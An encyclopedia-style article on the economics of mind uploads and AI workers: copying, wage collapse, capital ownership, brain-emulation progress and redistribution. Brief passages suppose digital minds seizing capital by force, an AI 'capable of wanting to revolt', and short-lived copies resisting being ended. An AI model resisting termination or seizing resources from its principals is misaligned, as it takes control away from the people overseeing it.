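# Class division and conflict between digital minds and biological humans

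## What uploads are and why they raise a question of class

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a person's mind onto a computer. Technicians would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and their connections, and run the model. The running model would be called an upload. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about the social effects of uploading since 1994, also calls it an "em", short for emulation. A "digital mind" is any mind that runs on a computer, whether an upload or an AI system, and the term leaves open whether that mind is conscious. A biological human is a person living in an ordinary human body.

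No upload exists, and nobody knows whether one ever will. But if digital minds could do most paid work, they and biological humans would support themselves in different ways, and each group might depend on the other. Writers disagree about who would own what in such a society and whether the two groups could live in peace.

### From brain to program

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) gave an early account of uploading. Neuroscientists first learn to model the small units of the brain, such as synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), single cells or clusters of cells. They need to know only how each unit's state changes with the signals it receives. Then they take a real brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and rebuild the brain in software. If the models are good enough, the program responds to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain.

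Uploading doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows its language. He argued that good enough unit models should exist, because ordinary physics is local and brain states are stable against small disturbances, but granted that they may be hard to find. He expected models with important faults, for instance in how hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. Even a good model would need at least crude eyes and fingers to stay sane and do useful work.

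A model can also imitate a person without being an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write in the author's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

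Whether an upload would feel anything is a separate dispute. Hanson thought that it must act as if it feels, since the original did, and that many people will therefore believe it does. An employer needs only the behaviour, but a court deciding whether someone may delete the upload would also need to consider whether it feels anything.

### Copying, speed, storage and cost

Four properties would set digital minds apart from biological humans as workers and as citizens.

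The most important property of uploads is that they can be copied. A technician could read out the state of one upload and write it into a second computer while the first kept running. The two minds would be identical at first, with the same skills and memories, and would then diverge as their experiences differed. All the copies descended from one original mind form a copy clan. Raising and training a human takes about two decades, whereas a copied contract lawyer (Hanson's example) could start work at once. In Hanson's account, the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories made hardware and someone paid for it.

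The second is speed. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, and a faster computer gives a mind more of it per calendar day. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience about 2.7 years in one day. The physical world would seem sluggish to it, and distant places would seem farther away. It would also find saving less attractive, because a 5 per cent return that takes one calendar year would take a thousand years of its subjective time. Hanson calculated, on assumptions about future nanomechanical computers, that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than normal and would draw about 16 watts.

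An upload could save a backup and, after an accident, restart from it in new hardware, losing only the experiences since the last save. Hanson called this near immortality "for those who could afford it". Stored minds could also be stolen, and he imagined pirates enslaving the copies in hidden places.

The fourth property, cheapness, is a forecast about hardware. A digital mind's running cost is the yearly cost of keeping it going, including hardware, energy and upkeep. Hanson supposed that with enough power and cooling, billions of tiny uploads could live and work in one high-rise building. If running costs did fall that far, a digital mind could live on a wage that would starve a human. But if it ran out of money, it could lose its brain and body together, a danger that Hanson called eviction and that no human employee faces in the same form.

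### Class among digital and biological minds

A class here is a group defined by how its members get their living and whom they depend on for it. Their living may come from work, property, transfers such as pensions, or an owner who maintains them. Class divisions need not match the division between digital minds and biological humans. An upload who was scanned early and holds shares in a thousand firms has more in common with a human landlord than with an indebted copy who must work to pay for her hardware.

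Still, the four properties push the two kinds of mind toward different sources of income. Cheap copies would compete hardest for wages, which most biological humans live on today, and humans who could no longer earn would need some other support. Three arrangements dominate the literature:

- Humans own the digital workers and take what they earn.
- Free digital minds do the work, while humans live on shares, land, loans and other property.
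- Digital minds hold both the wealth and the political power, and humans live on whatever those minds allow them.

Hanson's essay touches on all three. He hoped that uploads would be free and that humans would grow rich from investments, warned against treating uploads as property, and asked what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized capital by force.

### A short history of the idea

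Science fiction writers imagined recorded minds long before economists wrote about them, and the roboticist Hans Moravec described moving a mind from brain to machine in *Mind Children* (1988). Hanson's essay appeared six years later in *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. He said little about whether uploading was possible and asked how it would affect population, wages and politics.

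In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes drew on democratic theory to argue that rights should belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings with desires and plans, whatever their species, and that governments should ensure new technologies benefit everyone. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap to whole brain emulation in 2008, and in 2010 Carl Shulman considered how copy clans might cooperate far more closely than any human group. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) used standard economics and social science to describe a society of uploads. His colleague Bryan Caplan doubted that people would leave such useful workers free. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom widened the discussion to include AI systems that had never been human, and asked how humans could treat such minds well without losing everything to them.

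### How far brain emulation had come by late 2026

Researchers have not faithfully emulated any animal's brain. They have made the fastest progress in mapping brains. A connectome is a complete wiring diagram that shows every nerve cell and synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* the publication of a full map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which they called the largest brain map to date.

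Mammals are much further off. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain in the 2025 survey was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated 16,500 dollars for the first worm connectome to about 100 dollars in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would still cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

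A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines behaviour, including how strongly each cell responds and how chemical signals change its responses. Researchers need recordings from living brains to learn these details, but by 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues consider recording a more fundamental obstacle than mapping. They expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible, while recordings of single cells in those brains remain limited for the foreseeable future.

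In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a display of a working brain model. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written within weeks, argues that the demonstration was not an upload. Eon had joined an existing model of about 140,000 simplified neurons to an existing model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Existing controllers for walking and grooming then produced the movements. A short script with rules like "if dust, groom" would have produced much the same video. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who advises the company, had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit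 fly been uploaded?*, Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's complaint.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the same weakness experimentally in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the 302-neuron wiring diagram of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and the combination makes no biological sense. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated a brain.

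*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) reports a better test. The team ran a fly network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body without training any part of the model, using two fixed rules to link the network to the body's senses and legs. The virtual fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. When the team shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, the figure fell to 18 per cent, so the fly's success depended on which neurons were connected to each other. But only 7 of 15 known nerve pathways met the criteria the team had set beforehand, and an odour activated 68 per cent of the cells in one memory centre, against 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. The result, still a preprint, supports the view that wiring accounts for a good part of behaviour,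 but not the view that a scan of the wiring would be enough to bring back a particular animal, let alone a particular person.

Computing power is less of a bottleneck than data. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion model neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. They also cite an earlier simulation of a whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons. But the human-scale model took its large-scale structure from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve single synapses, and software generated the individual connections. The model therefore has as many neurons as a human brain but does not contain any person's memories. The size of the machine also shows that running costs are still far above what Hanson's crowded high-rise would require.

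### If AI comes first

Hanson's scenario depends on computers becoming powerful enough to run a brain, and scientists then learning to copy brains, before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch. He expected AI progress to be slow because designing an intelligent system seemed to require understanding intelligence. His evidence was his own impression after nine years in AI research, and he noted that many AI researchers disagreed.

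Events since then have not followed that order. By 2026 AI systems were writing software, proving mathematical results and carrying out parts of scientific research under human direction, while nobody had produced a faithful emulation of a fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Developers train current AI systems on huge amounts of data and understand little of what goes on inside them, whereas Hanson thought only uploading could avoid the need for such understanding. This doesn't prove that AI will match people in every job before uploads arrive, and AI tools have made brain mapping much cheaper. But even Eon Systems describes its aim as "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", which assumes that AI will get there first.

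The economics of copying is almost the same if AI arrives before uploads. An AI developer, like the owner of a trained upload, pays a large cost once and can then run as many copies as there is hardware for. The copies put the same pressure on wages and raise the same worry about theft. In two footnotes, Hanson applied his own advice to AI. He told readers to hold varied assets and not rely on wages in case AI came first, and he extended his warning against treating uploads as property to any AI "capable of wanting to revolt".

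Hanson's claims about motives are harder to transfer to AI systems that were never human. An upload starts with a human being's wishes, and in Hanson's model she agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which limits how low wages can fall. An AI system's wages might be limited only by its running cost, or it might want things that no human wants, depending on how its developers trained it. Uploads would also remember childhoods, and many would have living parents, spouses and friends in biological bodies. Hanson's case for peace relies on such ties. He argues that short people do not rise up against tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall. An AI system would start without these ties and would have to form them.

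Ownership also starts out differently for uploads and AI systems. A person who uploads herself might bring a name, savings and a claim to citizenship with her, whereas AI systems begin as the products of companies. In 1994 Hanson thought that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and that the owner would then have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

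## How copying lowers wages and shifts income to owners

People who own no digital minds would have to compete with them for wages. Hanson's 1994 essay follows that competition through a single trade.

### The contract lawyer

Someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who practises contract law. For simplicity, Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her paintings, her spouse and her job, while the copy would start from scratch. He thinks she might reasonably agree if the copy would consider its life worth living. For that, the copy needs enough income, from wages and any savings she gives it, to cover some minimum standard of living.

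The copy may not need savings. If contract lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lender can pay for a new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. The supply of lawyers then depends on hardware and credit rather than on how many students finish law school.

Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers what the next one can charge. Copying stays attractive until a copy's wage, after loan payments, falls to the minimum the original would accept on her behalf. Many uploads, perhaps most, would refuse to reason this way. Hanson's argument needs only a few who accept it, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Wages across the profession then fall close to the lowest that any capable lawyer will take. There are more contract lawyers than ever, but a large fraction of the profession are copies of one woman, and many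 lawyers who practised before lose their jobs.

Copying would lower wages more slowly in trades where no upload has experience. If the wage exceeds an upload's minimum by enough to cover the cost of learning the job, a lender can finance copies to learn it. A fast mind can learn quickly from books, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would be humans working at human speed. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'. A clan of near-identical uploads might do badly in creative work but better in contract law, where many standardised workers could share one reputation.

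Copying alone doesn't guarantee low wages; clans of copies also have to compete with each other. A clan without rivals could act like a software company. It would spend heavily on training one member, decide centrally how many copies to make, and sell their work for well above the cost of running one more copy. Hanson expected some clans to do this. Their high prices would last only until a rival clan learned to do the same work.

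### The lowest wage a copy can live on

A copy has to earn enough to pay for the hardware it runs on. Each year that hardware costs the interest on its purchase price, plus the value it loses through wear and the arrival of cheaper machines. With power, cooling and repairs added, the lowest wage that can sustain a copy is:

wage = (interest + depreciation) × hardware price + energy and upkeep

The right-hand side is the copy's running cost. For a free upload, the first part is her payment on a hardware loan that lasts as long as the hardware. For a mind with an owner, it is the amount the owner must earn back. An upload who insists on comforts beyond bare upkeep would need a higher wage, which she could get only until a less demanding worker underbid her.

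In an invented example, the hardware for one mind costs 1,000 dollars, interest is 10 per cent a year, depreciation is 30 per cent, and energy and upkeep cost 100 dollars a year. Each mind then costs 500 dollars a year to run, 400 of it for hardware, and the wage settles at that level. A biological human who does the same work can't charge more, because an employer would pay for another copy instead. If she needs 5,000 dollars a year to live, her job covers a tenth of that. But if she owns 50,000 dollars of capital, the same 10 per cent return brings in 5,000 dollars a year and she doesn't need the job.

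If the hardware price in this example halves, the wage drops to 300 dollars. If a rush to build more minds makes credit scarce and pushes interest up to 50 per cent, workers gain a little and lenders gain much more. The wage rises to 900 dollars, while 50,000 dollars of newly lent capital earns 25,000 dollars in interest.

### Selection for minds that accept low pay

Hardly any capable person today would work for just enough to cover their upkeep. Hanson grants that if people's values stayed as they are, the upload population would stop growing well before wages fell that low. But he expects values to change, because uploads willing to be copied at a low wage would multiply while the rest stayed few. Unlike a child, who may reject its parents' outlook, a copy starts with all of its original's attitudes. After enough rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from the few who valued life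 even when it was hard or short.

Human populations face a similar pressure, but it acts slowly. Hanson's example is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like that needs many generations to change a whole population, and economies now change much faster than that. Copying removes this delay, and investors would speed up the change further by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since those people would be most likely to repay their loans.

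In the long run, a clan grows by putting its earnings wherever they bring the highest return, which may be new copies, new skills or rest, so Hanson doesn't conclude that uploads would become as poor as possible. A clan that copies itself recklessly grows for a while but then loses ground, and one that is reluctant to copy itself shrinks. He expects spending that doesn't make workers more productive to disappear. Attitudes to death would also change. Most people would decline to create a copy that had a small chance of a fortune and a large chance of running out of money and losing its hardware. Someone who thinks that losing the copy is like forgetting a drunken party would accept, and over many such bets her clan would grow.

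Bryan Caplan, who reviewed *The Age of Em* for Econlib in June 2016, thought Hanson had not taken selection far enough. He asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", if only a tiny, hand-picked group is ever copied. Such workers would never ask for more than upkeep, so wages would fall to that level sooner than in Hanson's account. Both men are reasoning from theory, and their conclusion holds only if willingness to work for little varies among highly capable people and lasts through years of such work. Developers of AI systems could try to train this attitude directly instead of searching for people who have it.

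### Why wages might rise before they fall

The lawyer's case leaves out a force that has raised wages for two centuries. Machines make the people who work with them more productive, and employers then compete for those people. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an undated paper written in or after 1998, put both forces into one model. He started from a standard production equation:

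Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a cheaper computer makes the clerk who uses it more valuable. Hanson split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. Because H and U are added together, these machines compete with the clerk.

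While intelligent machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them and U is zero. The human wage is then α × Y / H, a fixed fraction of output per person, and it rises as computers get better. Eventually computers become so cheap that a machine worker earns its buyer as much as an ordinary computer does. Investors then buy machine workers until the two returns are equal, and from that point the wage follows a different rule:

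wage = (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall) × computer price

This simpler version of the running-cost formula counts the value a computer loses as newer ones get cheaper, but leaves out wear, energy and upkeep. With a steady interest rate, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson repeats robotics researchers' precedent for the reversal, in which carriages made horses more useful and then cars replaced them.

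He estimated the size of the effect using figures he considered conservative. The exponents were 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumed that population grew by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent, while computer prices halved every two years. In the model, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year without machine workers and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months, while wages halve every two years.

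In this version, machines become able to do every human job at the same time. Hanson also built a second version in which the human advantage varies by job, and computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. The change is still quick. If the human advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years. In the second version, wages can avoid the fall only if the human advantage in the last remaining jobs grows steeply and without limit.

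The model gives no date for when wages start to fall, because that depends on computer prices. Hanson defended its high growth rates with a projection from economic history. The median projection was that the world economy would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen. The projection had wide margins and the wage argument doesn't rest on it, but it is the only part of the paper that can be compared with events. Economists still find it plausible that wages would rise and then fall. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. He adds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It has done so in the past because human labour was the bottleneck.

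### Total wealth and the people who own it

The economy would grow even as wages fell, because the added workers would produce more goods and make factories, patents and land more productive for their owners. But the human ability to earn a wage, the main asset of most people alive today, would lose value. Hanson argues that everything else would gain more value than this asset loses, so uploads could in principle make almost everyone better off.

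Hanson also describes how most humans could get richer while their wages disappear. This would happen if most humans held about the same mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and a large part of upload wages went to repay those loans. The loans have to be enforceable, so he suggests that lenders could refuse credit to a whole copy clan after one member defaults on purpose. He also wanted markets where people could trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before those wages lost their value. In his growth model, income per human can similarly rise quickly, even as consumption per machine mind falls, if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, including a claim on what the machines earn.

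Economists have found that ordinary automation already has a milder effect of this kind. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) shows, in a model of the distribution of income and wealth, that automation raises inequality by increasing the return to wealth as well as through its effect on wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains that this process has been limited until now because capital needs workers to use it. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. When the rich accumulate capital, they therefore lower its return and raise the wages of the people who use it. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited in the essay, supports this account of capital and labour for the American economy. If robots can hold the hammers, extra capital stays useful and this limit disappears. Trammell expects capital's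 share of income, which has moved between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, to rise towards 100 per cent.

Owners of capital may not always receive all national income as automation approaches every task. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether they do.

Hanson's reassuring result applies to people who own varied assets, and many people own none. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no stock in 2022. The poorer half of the population keeps about half of its wealth in real estate, mostly the family home. A modest house in Kansas City isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity, and its value may not follow theirs. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) nonetheless predict that full automation will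 make most people vastly better off while wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They wrote this on the blog of Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work. Given the American figures, the prediction can be true for the poorest people only if they receive transfers or acquire capital first.

### Restrepo's model and the question of land

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, presents a model in which people still earn wages after full automation. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. In the model, some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. He suggests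 food, energy, science and security as likely examples. Other work, perhaps crafts, hospitality or design, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it.

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit while the number of humans stays the same. Leaving any bottleneck to humans alone would then hold back everything else, so firms eventually automate all of them. People can still do the work, but they no longer set its price:

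wage = compute needed to do the worker's job × price of using that compute

If renting enough compute to do a bookkeeper's job would cost 500 dollars a year, then a bookkeeper saves her employer that amount and earns the same. In a competitive rental market, the price of compute has to cover interest, depreciation and energy, so this is equivalent to the running-cost formula. People in supplementary jobs that firms leave to humans earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

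Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even using the higher estimate for brains, ten billion people would provide about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

Workers can earn a decent income from a tiny share of an enormous economy, and Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce what they produced before AGI. The move couldn't raise total output, because competitive markets already put everyone where they add the most. The group must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as it could inside. This result applies to total wages, and particular workers can still lose badly. If compute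 is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by know-how, each discovery affects some trade at once, and a group's wages drop suddenly when the last task that only they did is automated.

In Hanson's model, wages keep falling as computers get cheaper, while in Restrepo's they settle at a level above zero. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about which other inputs are scarce. Restrepo's zone needs only people and compute. If it also needs land, electricity or steel, it has to outbid the AGI economy for them, and he concedes that his proof then fails, though he adds that AGI would help expand their supply. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give rare earth minerals as an example of an input that human work can't readily replace. They also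 note that today's workers already use a great deal of automation, so these workers can learn little about their own prospects from a comparison with an economy that has none. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accounts for the fixed supply of land. Duplicating the whole Earth, with every worker, machine and field, would double output and leave wages unchanged. But land cannot be duplicated, so when workers and machines multiply, output grows proportionally less than they do, and each worker adds less to output.

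How fast wages fall as copying adds labour depends on which other inputs are scarce. Suppose output follows an illustrative Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and the amount of land is fixed. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves. If labour grows a thousandfold but capital, such as factories and roads, does not grow, the wage falls by 94 per cent. In this example, a shortage of capital lowers wages far more than a shortage of land, but investors can relieve it by building more.

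Barnett thinks innovation may offset both pressures for many years after AGI, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall to the least on which any worker can survive. Before the Industrial Revolution, that was the cost of feeding a human. If a machine worker needs less, wages fall to the cost of its energy, and it may outbid farmers for their land. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. He bases these guesses on his own impressions, not on the model.

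He also addresses the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. The principle is correct, but it shows only that people gain by specialising and trading, and they could still earn too little to buy food.

### What could hold human wages up

Expensive hardware would protect workers for as long as it stayed expensive. In the invented example, the wage reaches the 5,000 dollars that a human needs if hardware for one mind costs 12,250 dollars instead of 1,000. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 29 per cent a year, but chip prices have not kept to that rate. Thompson and colleagues show that the price of a microprocessor of given quality fell by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. Specialised chips kept improving for longer. Better algorithms have also made up for much of the shortfall,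 improving language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on mathematics, science and game benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

The number of agents that can run at once is a tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Even 171 million is small beside a world workforce of more than three billion people. Costs also differ between jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that humans would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

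Physical work may be automated last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that moving and handling things takes far more compute than abstract reasoning. Physical jobs can then stay with humans for a long time and preserve a share of income for labour, but they stay permanently only if machines can never do them or compute stops growing. Meanwhile, the owners of scarce machines collect high rents. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect computers and robots to be the slowest-growing essential input, so they expect the share of income going to computers and robots to approach 100 per cent.

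Some customers will want a human however cheap the machine is. Thompson and colleagues point to sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. In a variant of Hanson's growth model, people keep spending a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide, so human wages rise with the economy. When he cut labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, the economy doubled every 27 months. At that speed, a wage that had fallen by four fifths at the start would recover in five to six years and keep rising.

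Restrepo doubts that many services are so secure from automation. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew her perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. If enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that compute caps the therapist's wage, however rich the clients become. Hanson's variant has no such cap, because it assumes that customers won't accept a machine as a substitute. The two disagree about future tastes, on which there is little evidence. Demand for human services would also have to support billions of people, not just a few star athletes.

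Governments could also limit copying. Hanson expected voters to react strongly to wage competition from "machine-people" and perhaps to ban or restrict copies. An effective limit would keep copies expensive, as a hardware shortage would. In the invented example, if employers needed a permit for each copy and permits rented for 4,500 dollars a year, a copy would cost 5,000 dollars and the human could live on her wage. The 4,500 dollars would go to whoever held the permit, and Growiec and colleagues include state-issued compute and robot permits among the redistributive policies they survey. Hanson doubted that a ban would last because, without a world government or a strong treaty, some country would allow copying, and people elsewhere might do it in secret. Delay would also give hardware more time to get cheaper, making the eventual change more sudden.

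In a review on Econlib, Caplan disputes the forecast in Hanson's *The Age of Em* that the economy would double every month. Hanson argues partly from 3D printers, some of which can make half of their own parts in about three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, such a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. Caplan replies that an economy has hundreds of bottlenecks that a printer does not, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and location. Humans would also have to do any crucial task that uploads did badly, and they would work at their usual pace. Caplan says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate.

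Growth that fast has no precedent, and Caplan's doubts about it are reasonable, but they weaken the wage forecast less. If growth is held back by a task that only humans can do, human pay rises, as in Hanson's variant with human services. But if it is held back by land, minerals or building permits, every additional copy competes for the same limited supply. The owners of that supply gain, and wages can fall even though the economy hardly grows.

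## Who would be rich, poor or dependent, and what redistribution could do

Falling wages would hurt everyone who lives on them, but society wouldn't divide neatly into human owners and digital workers, because many humans own nothing and some uploads could become very rich. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an email exchange from March and April 2006, Hanson and the sociologist James Hughes argue about who would need help in such a society and who should pay for it. They agree on much of the forecast but disagree about how much politics could change it and what "poor" would mean.

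### Eight classes

Hanson named three distinctions that would matter in a society with uploads: whether a person is a biological human or an upload, is rich or poor, and has few copies or many. He counted the eight resulting classes but did not describe each one, so the descriptions in the table are inferred from his account of loans, copying and wages. "Poor" here means having an income near or below the cost of staying alive. A biological human can have many copies only if the scan left her body unharmed.

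| Class | Where the income comes from | Whom the person depends on | Ways to leave the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rich, few copies | Shares, land and loans to uploads | Borrowers who repay, and courts that protect property | Can upload and stay rich; becomes poor if her investments fail |
| Human, rich, many copies | Investments, plus any agreed share of her copies' earnings | Her copies' success and their willingness to pay | Can upload and join her clan |
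| Human, poor, few copies | Small savings, state payments or a job that machines have not taken | Taxpayers, relatives or an employer | Can lower her living costs by uploading, if someone pays for the scan |
| Human, poor, many copies | State payments, after spending a flat fee for her scan | Taxpayers; her copies owe her nothing | Can upload, but would then compete with her own copies |
| Upload, rich, few copies | Investments | Firms that pay dividends, and whoever keeps her hardware running | Can make copies, or spend her money and become poor |
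| Upload, rich, many copies | A skill that no other clan has, or capital bought early | Customers who have no other supplier | Becomes poor if a rival clan learns the skill and she owns little else |
| Upload, poor, few copies | Occasional work, savings or a gift from her original | Lenders and hardware owners | Can retrain on credit or run more slowly; otherwise faces eviction |
| Upload, poor, many copies | Wages close to running cost | Employers, lenders and hardware owners | Can rarely save alone; the clan may pool money to buy its own hardware |

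Uploading would let some poor humans support themselves because it lowers the cost of living. In the invented example earlier, a human needs 5,000 dollars a year and a digital mind needs 500. Someone with savings of 5,000 dollars and a 10 per cent return has an income of 500 dollars, which would support her for about five weeks as a human or a full year as an upload. She would still be poor, and she would have to believe that the upload was really her. If the scan left her body alive, the upload could support herself, but the human would still not have enough to live on.

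Writers disagree about which class most humans would join. Hanson's blog post *Em Redistribution*, written as he was finishing *The Age of Em*, forecasts that humans would typically have industrial-era incomes, far above subsistence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is gloomier. A passage quoted in the discussion post *Superintelligence 18* suggests that most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings" or on state subsidies. They would be very poor in a world with anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality. The outcome depends on how much people own when wages fall and how fast the human population grows afterwards.

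The line between humans and uploads may not last either. Giulio Prisco, who commented on the debate, expected minds to merge, split, borrow bodies and paste in each other's memories until hardly anyone was purely human or upload. He accepted that today's economic and political models would still apply to the first wave of uploading, when most of the disputed redistribution would have to happen.

### Fast and slow minds, large and small clans

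Hanson expects thinking twice as fast to cost about twice as much over a wide range of speeds. Fast minds would therefore need higher incomes, and firms would pay for them where speed mattered most, for instance in negotiations or coordinating a large project. He imagines a firm in which all the front-line managers report to one very fast boss, who owns much of the business. Because minds that often talk to each other need similar speeds, he expects speeds to cluster at a few standard levels, which people would come to treat as ranks.

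Uploads who could no longer earn a living would end up running slowly. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, describes how an upload whose mind had become too inflexible to learn new skills could retire and run very slowly and cheaply, if she had saved enough. If running at human speed cost 500 dollars a year, retirement at a hundredth of that speed would cost about 5 dollars a year, plus the cost of storing her state. She would experience less than four days in each calendar year. "Spurs" rank below even the retired. They are copies that exist for a few subjective hours to finish a task and then end. A spur has only the energy and computing time its task requires, so it can't improve its position. Hanson doesn't expect spurs to resist being ended, but the reviewer thought they might, since each would be a fully aware person.

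Clans of copies would differ enormously in size. In his 1994 essay, Hanson warned that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if hardware was already so cheap that the earliest uploads ran very fast. Employers would know the work of the early clans, whose members would also have much more experience. An equally talented person who uploaded a year later might find no work. Hanson concluded that delaying uploads would worsen inequality, because hardware would meanwhile improve and give the first clans a bigger lead.

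Within the working population, however, incomes would be fairly equal, because most wages would be close to running cost. *Em Redistribution* distinguishes this from inequality between clans, which would differ in size, resources and respect. Governments today redistribute almost entirely between families in the same country, based on income, and almost never from families with many descendants to families with few. Hanson therefore expects little redistribution from large clans to small ones, even though clan size would be the most visible inequality. He would let each clan handle differences among its own members, much as parents today decide how to treat their children.

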